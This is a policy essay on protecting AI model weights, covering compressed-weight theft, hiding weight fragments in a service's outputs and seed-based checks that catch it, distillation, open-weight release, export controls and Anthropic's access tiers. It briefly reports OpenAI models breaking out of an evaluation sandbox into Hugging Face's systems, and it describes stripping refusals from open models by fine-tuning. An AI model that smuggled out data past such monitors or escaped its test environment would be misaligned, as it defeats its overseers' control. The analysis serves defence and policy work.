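Ordinary compression has to leave a model fast to run. A thief does not need this, and can repair the damage later with a little more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much difference this makes. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and retrained the result on about a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of its original training. At 1.15 bits per weight, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits, it fell to 48.4%. Random weights with the same retraining scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the retraining.

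The first of these results, a reduction from 16 bits to 1.15, is closer to fourteenfold compression than the sixteenfold the paper reports. A model that the developer already stores at 4 bits would shrink only about three and a half times. The score of a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though that model was also retrained much less. The largest figure, a possible 160-fold compression of a model with 70 billion parameters, is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and nobody fully tested whether the compressed model still worked.

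Brown and colleagues also estimated how compression would change the time needed for a theft in which an intruder hides pieces of the weights in a public service's normal answers. They assumed a model of 3.6 terabytes, up to 200,000 accounts under the thief's control, and room for hidden data in a tenth of the output. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, their formula gives 6,000 days for the uncompressed model and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also receives one picture a day, those times fall to 118 days and under 4 days. They assumed a 0.1% chance of discovery per day, so a thief would have a 0.2% chance of going unnoticed for 6,000 days and an 83% chance of going unnoticed for 188 days.

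These inputs are guesses, and a compression factor of 32 is beyond the point where even the small model lost eight percentage points. The comparison between text and pictures is more useful because it holds at any level of compression. A thief can smuggle out far more data through a service that sends images, sound or video than through one that sends text, so it helps to keep the machines that hold the language model's weights separate from those that produce media.

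The same paper tests several defences. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10%. A watermark hidden in the weights worked better. It recorded when and where a copy was in use, took a tenth of a second to compute, and survived some further training, though the paper did not test it against attempts to remove it. A watermark cannot prevent theft, but a developer could use it to identify which data centre a stolen copy came from.

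Defenders can also use compression, to serve more readers under the same cap. With a language model's predictions, a compressor can use fewer bits for likely tokens. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations. A general-purpose model reduced the text to 18% of its size as plain token codes, and versions tuned to the topic reduced it to 9%. At 9%, the ten-year cap above would serve about 140 readers instead of 13. However, the sender and receiver must run the same model and get exactly the same numbers from it, because tiny rounding differences between machines can make a message unreadable.

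The team also tested a version of the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem and then asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, so only ten bits had to leave the machine holding the valuable weights. On the easier sets of problems, Haiku then solved between 23% and 72% of those that it had failed but the larger models could solve. On harder sets the range was 7% to 38%. Much of the improvement on the easier sets came from asking the questions, since Haiku did nearly as well there when it answered them itself. Opus was also given the correct answers, which it would not have in real use. Keeping the strongest model behind a very narrow channel is a promising idea, but these results probably overstate how well it works.

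The paper argues that defenders can set tighter limits because text compresses better than weights, but the team did not measure how well weights compress. Compared with the results of Brown and colleagues, the gap looks too small to support the argument: text compresses about elevenfold with no loss, while a small model's weights compress about fourteenfold with some damage and extra work to repair it. Shortening the model's answers reduces text to 3 or 4% of its original size, which restores the defender's advantage if users accept terser replies.

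### Checking that answers are what they seem

A public service cannot operate under a cap of a few kilobits, so it needs a way to distinguish ordinary answers from ones that contain stolen data. The verification study by Rinberg and colleagues relies on the fact that the software picks each token using pseudorandom numbers, which it generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, input and seed should therefore get almost the same output.

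In this design, the service logs every request, answer and seed. A separate machine takes a random sample of these and computes which tokens the model could have produced without tampering. Rounding differences between runs leave more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions. If an intruder has altered an answer to carry hidden data, some tokens will fall outside the plausible set and raise an alarm. To stay undetected, the intruder must choose among the plausible tokens. A choice among *n* tokens carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which is zero when only one token is plausible. Checking an answer also takes less compute than generating it, because the machine can process the finished text all at once instead of token by token.

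On an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, this left an intruder less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a service that handles millions of requests. The guarantee holds only if the logs and the checking machine are secure and the intruder has no other way to get data out of the building.

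A delay of 200 days gives a security team time to find the intruder, and the stolen model may be out of date by the time the theft is complete. But compressing the weights first would shorten the delay. If the terabyte is a 16-bit file and fourteenfold compression works as well on it as on the small Qwen model, 200 days becomes about two weeks. A developer would therefore want to combine this check with traffic limits and good monitoring.

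### Insiders and suppliers

This arithmetic helps little against someone who can carry a drive out of the building. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and SL2 does not cover them. From SL3 upwards, the main remedy is to have researchers use the model through software that never gives them the whole weights file. They can still send the model inputs and study its inner workings. RAND's experts also strongly favoured confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted while they are in use.

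The SL5 draft also sorts jobs into five tiers by access to the protected models, with deeper background checks at each higher tier. Staff in the middle tier must report foreign contacts, and those in the top tier accept restrictions on later employment. Only top-tier staff may enter the secure area unescorted, two authorised people must be present there at all times, and sensitive operations on the weights need two approvals. But a company cannot investigate its employees as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state that has years to recruit or plant someone.

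Two incidents in October 2026 show how these risks can arise. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. Separately, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under twelve hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

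Outsiders can't learn much from either case about how well the weights are protected, since a well-run company keeps them away from its payroll software. The Anthropic intrusion does show that a supplier's weakness can become the developer's, which is why RAND's SL3 calls for suppliers to be as secure as the company they serve. A microphone in a conference room could be very useful for stealing ideas, though not for stealing a terabyte of weights.

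### Imitating a model through its answers

A rival can also get much of a model's value without obtaining its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to respond in the same way. Developers routinely do this to make small models from their own large ones. An outsider who does it without permission gets an imitation with different weights, and has to pay for the training. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes, and Anthropic published a report in February 2026 on large-scale attempts to imitate its models.

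The defences described so far do little to stop someone from training an imitation on a model's answers. Brown and colleagues used about a billion tokens of text for their retraining. That many tokens of answers would take up about two gigabytes, a five-hundredth of the size of a one-terabyte model, and could be sent out in about a week even under the ten-year cap. Checking the answers against the seed would find nothing wrong, because each one is exactly what the model should have produced. The pattern of requests can reveal an imitator, so developers look for groups of accounts that behave alike. They also limit how much each account can ask and hide the model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training. All of these measures can inconvenience honest customers, and an imitator can spread requests over more accounts.

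Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which imitations were usually much weaker than the original model. Distillation is therefore a poor substitute for theft if the aim is to have the best model, but a better one for a rival that already has a strong model and wants to catch up in a particular skill. A developer can reduce this leakage but cannot end it while it sells the model's answers, so it can always protect the file better than it can protect the model's capabilities.

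### Stealing the methods

The last route is to learn how the developer made the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, its term for designs, training techniques and other know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It lists 44 ways to steal these insights, most carried over from the report on weights. The six new ones include watching screens, getting people to reveal information in conversation, and hiring or pressuring former employees.

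A thief who steals a model gets one model that is ready to use, whereas a stolen method must first be applied in training, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers. A rival that has these can use the method in every model it trains afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained this technique before publication could have made all its later language models more usable.

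Size does not protect a company's methods. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, is simple enough that someone could have given it away in a phone call. A 500-word description is about 3,000 bytes, which could be sent out in one second even under the ten-year cap. Methods also spread through code, documents, meetings and people's heads, so a company cannot lock them in one room. The study's twenty experts worried most about human sources, including employees who let something slip at a conference or a party. They thought even amateurs could use some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

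The report's main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people know a whole method. This conflicts with how research is usually done, where people benefit from meeting others who have the missing half of an idea.

### The price of strict security

Critics of strict security object that it slows research and concentrates control over AI in fewer hands. The first objection has good support from security experts. RAND says that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity than the levels below it, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels to reshape how a company operates, with isolated offices, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company that adopted all these measures could fall behind one that did not, and the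 more capable model would then be the less protected one.

Protecting weights disrupts work less than keeping methods secret. Most staff need to use a model but very few need to copy it, so good interfaces can give researchers nearly everything they want without letting them copy the file. A company can also set different security levels for different assets, such as SL4 for weights and SL2 for methods, and can leave its weaker models outside the enclave. Strict protection therefore seems worth the disruption for the weights of a few dangerous models, but the case for strict secrecy about methods is much less clear. Many methods are useful to everyone, rivals may find them independently within months, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ones a company should keep secret.

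The complaint that strict security concentrates control is harder to answer. Only rich companies can build SL5 facilities. If private vetting proves inadequate, they will need government help, which gives the government more control over them. Fewer people inside would have access to the strongest models, and outside researchers might have none. Defenders of strict security can reply that theft gives a copy to the thief, most likely a powerful state or a criminal group, and does not spread control to the public. The thief has no customers, regulators or published policies to restrain it. Rules that require two people for any sensitive operation also restrain the company's own staff, including senior staff.

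This reply is a good argument against leaving models open to theft, but it does not show that only the current owner should have them. Strong security protects whoever controls the model, including company leaders who misuse a model they are authorized to control. It is also weakest against the owner's own government. RAND notes that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically.

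## Publishing the weights: what is gained and what cannot be undone

Some developers publish their models' weights, which others spend heavily to protect. An open-weight release normally consists of the weights, the code and settings for running them, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a description of the model and a licence. It rarely includes the training data, so users can adapt the model but can't rebuild it or check everything that went into it. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* therefore places open-weight models in a "middle band" of openness. The release also leaves out the classifiers that screen requests to the developer's own hosted version. Even if the developer publishes them, whoever runs the model decides whether to use them.

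Some licences allow almost any use, while others set conditions, such as Moonshot's for large hosting businesses. A user who breaks these conditions may have to pay damages, but the model still runs.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses four abilities it has over a hosted model. It can't withdraw the model, since users have their own copies. It can't make users accept a patch, since they can keep the flawed version after it publishes a corrected one. It can't monitor use, because requests never pass through its machines, and it can't cut off users, because they have no accounts to close. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter supporting open weights that many technology companies signed, concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

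### Why nobody can recall a published model

If a developer deletes its download page, existing copies still work, and anyone who has one can post it elsewhere. People who download such a copy can check that it is identical to the original by computing a short fingerprint of the file and comparing it with the one the developer published.

Asking everyone to delete the file would not work even if nearly everyone were willing. Suppose that 1,000 people have it and each has a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is

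0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. One surviving copy is enough to make a thousand more.

A published model becomes less important as better ones appear, which reduces some dangers more than others. Software companies can fix the flaws that an old model can find, but a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen might be just as useful for that purpose ten years later.

### Who can still act after publication

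Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". There are four obvious places to look for these chokepoints.

| Control point | What a government can demand there | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites, such as Hugging Face | Removal of the file; warnings | People who have a copy or use a foreign site |
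| Cloud hosts | Refusal to serve the model; checks on who rents many chips | Owners of their own machines; customers of foreign hosts |
| Chip sellers | Limits on new computing capacity | Anyone with enough chips already; users of small models |
| Businesses that deploy the model | Limits on what it may do in a product; human approval of risky actions | Criminals and private users |

US export controls mostly do not apply to model weights once they are published. The government can require a licence to send unpublished weights abroad, but a general exception covers software that is freely available to the public, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains. The one US rule written for weights has a similar exemption. In January 2025, the Biden administration put controls on closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but exempted open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's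 *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says the exemption exists because nobody can practically contain weights after publication. The Commerce Department does not currently enforce the rule.

Once a model's weights are published, the law can control chips and some of the model's outputs more easily than the weights themselves. The government can stop sales of chips to a particular buyer or for a particular purpose. An essay in Just Security points out that technical information with military uses can fall under export law even when an AI system generated it. Someone in Texas who uses a downloaded model to produce such information and emails it abroad may need a licence, but the authorities could enforce this only if they found out about the email.

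How well the four control points work depends on the model's size, and none of them does much about a small model on a laptop. Few people own machines that can run Kimi K3, so cloud hosts are a good place to look for misuse of it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. But a criminal needs only one working copy for a short time, and a week of Kimi K3 costs about $11,000 at the price in Hyperstack's test. A host that wanted to stop misuse would therefore have to know its customers.

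### The argument for release

Most defences of open weights combine practical benefits, such as lower cost and privacy, with a claim about power. The claim about power goes roughly like this:

1. The company that runs a hosted model, or a government with authority over that company, can withdraw it from its users.
2. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a user has downloaded.
3. A user with such a copy can therefore leave a supplier that raises its prices, worsens its service or gives in to a government.
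4. Suppliers and governments treat people better when those people can leave.
5. So open weights protect users, including those who never download anything.

The US order of June 2026 is proof enough of the first premise. The second is true of the file, but a file is not a working service, and this weakens the third. How much it does so is easiest to see from the supplier's side. A customer will stay with a hosted model until leaving becomes the better deal, so the supplier can charge up to

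highest price = cost of running the open model + cost of switching + extra value of the hosted model

Suppose a firm could run Kimi K3 on rented chips for $46,000 a month, switching would cost it $4,000 a month spread over the contract, and the supplier's hosted model is worth $30,000 a month more to it than Kimi K3. The supplier can then charge up to $80,000 a month before the firm leaves. The switching cost and the $30,000 are invented, but expensive hardware and a large gap in capability both weaken the firm's threat to leave.

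Most users don't need their own hardware to use an open model, because they can buy access from one of several competing hosts and pay only for what they use. This competition protects them well against a supplier that overcharges, but not against a government with authority over all the hosts. Owning enough chips to run the model solves that problem, but it has become more expensive as the best open models have grown from one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion.

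Measurements put the best open models several months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates the average lag at about three months on its own index, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading open models four to seven months behind, depending on the task, as Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. It had tested Chinese models from mid-April, before Kimi K3, which ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch. Open and closed developers have both released stronger models since then, and at the end of 2026 the best open models are still Chinese and some months behind.

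An average lag is a poor guide to how well a model will do any one job. A translator would hardly notice using a model that was five months behind. But Kimi K3 fell far short of the best closed models in the British and American test of break-ins, so a security team that switched to it might lose the abilities it needed.

A further weakness is that updates may stop. A downloaded model never gets worse, but it doesn't learn about new software or events unless someone retrains it. Its developer may keep the next version private, or a government may forbid its release. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's free models to Huawei's approach to telecoms: the supplier gives the weights away and sells the "stack" of products around them, which creates a new dependency. Users can leave with the version they have, but those counting on the next free version still depend on the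 supplier.

The fourth premise seems right about companies but doubtful about governments. The availability of strong open models did not deter the United States from issuing its June order. When Kimi K3 appeared a few weeks later, US officials threatened its maker with sanctions, which would make it harder for customers to leave. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. If the essay is right, losing customers may eventually persuade officials to deny less, but that would be slow, and a government with an immediate security concern may well accept the loss.

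The argument therefore holds for organisations that have their own chips or a choice of hosts, and for work that a slightly older model can do. That covers a great many users, but it does not follow that open weights will restrain a determined government.

### The argument against release

Critics of open release rarely object to all of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom some accused of wanting a ban, replied that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", as SiliconANGLE reports. The serious argument concerns a few models:

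1. Some capabilities would lead to catastrophe if everyone had them, because a few people would misuse them.
2. Anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights.
3. Nobody can recall the copies.
4. So developers should not publish a model that has such a capability.

The second premise is well supported. A model refuses requests because training made refusal likely, and a little more training on examples of compliance can undo this. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says this sometimes takes only minutes. He describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. This doesn't show that the answer would have worked in a laboratory. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse, but an attacker who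 has that material can try to train the model on it.

MacCarthy replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, by distilling them or fine-tuning them through the developer's service. This is true, but a developer that notices someone doing it can close the account, and a distilled imitation is usually weaker than the original. MacCarthy's conclusion that open models need the same tests as closed ones does not depend on this comparison. If anything, the tests matter more for open models, because the developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them.

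The first premise raises the question of whether any open model is that dangerous yet. Buytaert, in *Responsibility follows control*, had seen no public evidence of one by July 2026, though he thought it only a matter of time. He would let a government block a release only if it were clear that the release would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or channel.

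Both parts of his test rightly measure added risk. A model that is no better than one already on thousands of hard drives adds almost no risk. If a foreign rival will publish an equally capable model four months from now, blocking a release delays the added risk by at most four months. That delay could still help a lot if software companies use the time to fix flaws.

However, each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so twenty releases could each pass the test and together add a great deal of risk. A government that used the test would also need a fixed limit, such as a cap on how much a published model may help with biological weapons, even if it helps only slightly more than the previous model.

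Computer security offers good evidence that defenders also gain from open models. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main download site for open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. So it ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. According to Uren, the model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and none of the sensitive data left the company.

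This shows that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can cause to refuse their requests. It doesn't show that the model has to be open to everyone, since the developer of a hosted model could have given Hugging Face special access in advance. In biology the balance looks worse for defenders, because making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing a program. The argument against release is therefore stronger for models that could help make pathogens than for models that find software flaws.

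Where the danger is uncertain, irrevocability is a good reason to test first. A developer can publish later if it waits, but it can't unpublish. Suppose that a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that two months of testing would catch the danger four times in five. Testing removes a 4% chance of the harm and costs two months of the benefits of release. It is worth doing if the harm would exceed

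2 ÷ 0.04 = 50 months of benefits

It might not be for an ordinary fraud tool, but it plainly is for anything that could kill many people. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also looks for a path between fully open and fully closed models, because the best open models bring real benefits but nobody can recall them.

### Could a ban work?

Proposals to restrict open weights came under active discussion in Washington in July 2026. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists the reported options as trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order on open models. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty.

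"A ban" can mean at least three things: a government could forbid its own developers to publish weights, forbid its companies to use foreign weights, or forbid sites and hosts to distribute a particular model. A ban on publishing is the easiest to enforce, because the developers are few and well known, and it takes effect before any copies exist. It doesn't stop foreign developers from publishing. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

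A ban on use would work against companies with lawyers and auditors. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that it would stop only legitimate users, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child pornography despite the same objection, and that bad actors would still need a download site or cloud host, many of which are under US authority. He admits that the US has no authority over offshore hosts and proposes an agreement with China to deal with them.

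He is right that a ban can reduce harm even if some people evade it. But his comparisons work better for harms that add up case by case, like shootings, than for harms where a single success could be catastrophic. The people most willing to cause a catastrophe are also the least likely to be deterred by the removal of a download page. A ban on distribution looks most useful when the model is so large that its users need a data centre, and when the ban comes before many copies exist.

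Restrictions on open weights mainly hurt ordinary users. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. An essay in Just Security argues that even a milder control, such as making developers check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, would destroy "the core of open access" and do little about misuse at home. A ban on foreign weights would also weaken digital sovereignty by taking away a company's best fallback if its hosted supplier cut it off. American companies would then depend more on the few American developers that sell access to leading models.

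### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a ban on publishing would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley. In the early 1990s, he wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. United States* a federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, by two votes to one.

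The court found that the code was expression because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It then found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. Courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, but these rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and offered no proper review by a court.

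*Bernstein* supports publishing weights less strongly than its fame suggests. The judges said they were not treating all software as expressive, and they left open the status of object code, the version that machines run. The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the ruling. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the rehearing never took place. In a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, another appeals court held that code was speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the code did.

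Weights look more like object code than source code, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, as a cryptographer can by reading a page of code. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and publish them so that others can check results, which gives a court some reason to treat publication as scientific communication. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also examines the difference between what weights express and what they do.

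Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive a model's outputs, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set a model's aims. If courts accept this, a developer could argue that weights are also protected because they record its editorial choices. But a restriction on weights would still let people read the same outputs from a hosted version, so the right to receive information is a weaker argument against it than against a ban on the whole model.

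Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This is sensible, because Mark and Scher class restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, despite doubting that weights are speech, so a careless licensing law could fail in court. The faults of the licensing scheme in *Bernstein* suggest that a careful law needs narrow criteria, a short deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge. These protections would help developers even if weights turned out not to be speech.

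### What governments allow now

US policy has shifted without producing a clear rule. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Michael Kratsios of the White House science office suggested the government opposed export controls on open weights. President Trump later rejected any mandatory licence for publishing or releasing new models in an executive order, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). In July 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

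According to MacCarthy, the government's new, nominally voluntary review of powerful models apparently excludes open-weight ones. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers among the things outsiders could not determine. American developers can therefore publish weights without a federal licence, but they have little assurance that this will last.

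China's government supports open release and has proposed registering it. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, and took comments until 15 November. Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. New open-source releases would get automatic licences. The ministry told reporters that this would allow export practically on filing, according to the news site Ifeng (2026). The draft is stricter about attack tools. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws.

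Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before transferring or licensing them abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration is a light burden because approval is automatic, but it gives the government advance notice of each release, and officials could later make approval harder to get.

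AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model over the internet. China proposes to control transfers of the technology instead, which is nearly the reverse of American practice. The United States has treated access to a hosted model as an export but has not controlled published weights.

The European Union permits open release and eases some of the rules for it. Its AI Act exempts developers who release general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from part of the required paperwork, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. The largest K2-Horizon model is well below that threshold, with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in its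 main training stage. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its own download page but could not recall the copies others had already downloaded.

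## How companies decide who may use a model, and who decides inside them

A developer that keeps its weights private can choose its users, and it usually sorts them into tiers. Anyone with an account can use its public models. Customers who prove who they are and what they do may get a model with fewer restrictions, and selected partners may get one that isn't on general sale. Some models, and early versions of nearly all models, are available only to the company's staff. Selective access goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI.

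A company can use the same weights for different access tiers. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The tier therefore depends mostly on which filters Anthropic applies to an account.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic gave the model to eleven named organisations, including Apple, Microsoft,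 JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose partners for whom a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a few places, since one repair at a big supplier protects all its customers. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, and it had admitted at most about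 one in a thousand of them.

Organisations that had been left out spent two months pressing Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body to get access. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that the agency had spent weeks petitioning a private American company to see a threat to Europe's infrastructure. British banks still had no access in mid-July, as Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

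The White House opposed a plan to give 120 companies access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reported reason was a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic denied in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June, Anthropic expanded access further than that plan would have, after what it said were weeks of work with the US government and others.

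Other critics cared more about who wrote the list than how long it was. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objects that a private company was deciding alone whose infrastructure to defend first. The essay adds that Anthropic had not published how often Mythos raised false alarms, so outsiders could not judge how dangerous the model was. It also calls for access for specialists in medical devices and industrial control systems. Mythos may be weak at finding flaws in such unusual software by itself, but an attacker who knows the field could make up for that. Scorah and Petras's *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (2026) calls for seats for workers and watchdogs.

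OpenAI criticised the selection indirectly when it announced its own security programme, saying it wanted to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access" (quoted in Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*). Yet OpenAI also vets researchers before giving them a version of its model with fewer guardrails, so the difference is that it lets people apply instead of picking partners.

Free Systems proposes putting Glasswing under an independent body with its own board and funding, whose decisions would bind every leading developer. The essay acknowledges that a badly designed body could become a cartel, with newcomers having to ask established companies for licences. Anthropic has itself suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run such work in the medium term.

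### From invitation to application

RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, what published criteria they use, and what someone excluded from a tier can do about it. In October 2026 Anthropic partly answered these questions by moving Glasswing's members into a programme with written rules. The table summarises those rules, as set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who may apply | What they must show | Approved users | Target for a decision |
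|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity, a description of their security work, basic account security | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | Also background checks, controlled devices and proof of professional testing | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems, and work that they can't do in the Red Team tier | 25 | None |

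An independent researcher can now get access with a passport and a paid account, which was hardly possible when Anthropic chose users by invitation. An approved security firm needs Anthropic's separate permission to use the model for clients. Those clients may receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but may not send requests to the model themselves. If an organisation in either of the upper tiers exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back under the limit.

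Applicants have little recourse. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but to the same company, and Anthropic keeps "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. It reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government, so American officials take part in deciding whether a European grid operator can use that tier to test its own network.

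### Exclusion by ownership

Anthropic refuses some customers because of where they or their owners are based, whatever their work. Its terms already barred use in unsupported regions, including China, but companies based there got around this through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), no US AI company had limited sales to China in this way before.

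Indirect ownership makes the 50% line harder to apply. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a Dutch software firm. The Chinese company's indirect share of the Dutch firm is 36% (60% of 60%), which is under the line, but its majority at each step lets it choose the Dutch firm's directors. Anthropic says its concern is control, so it would presumably exclude the Dutch firm.

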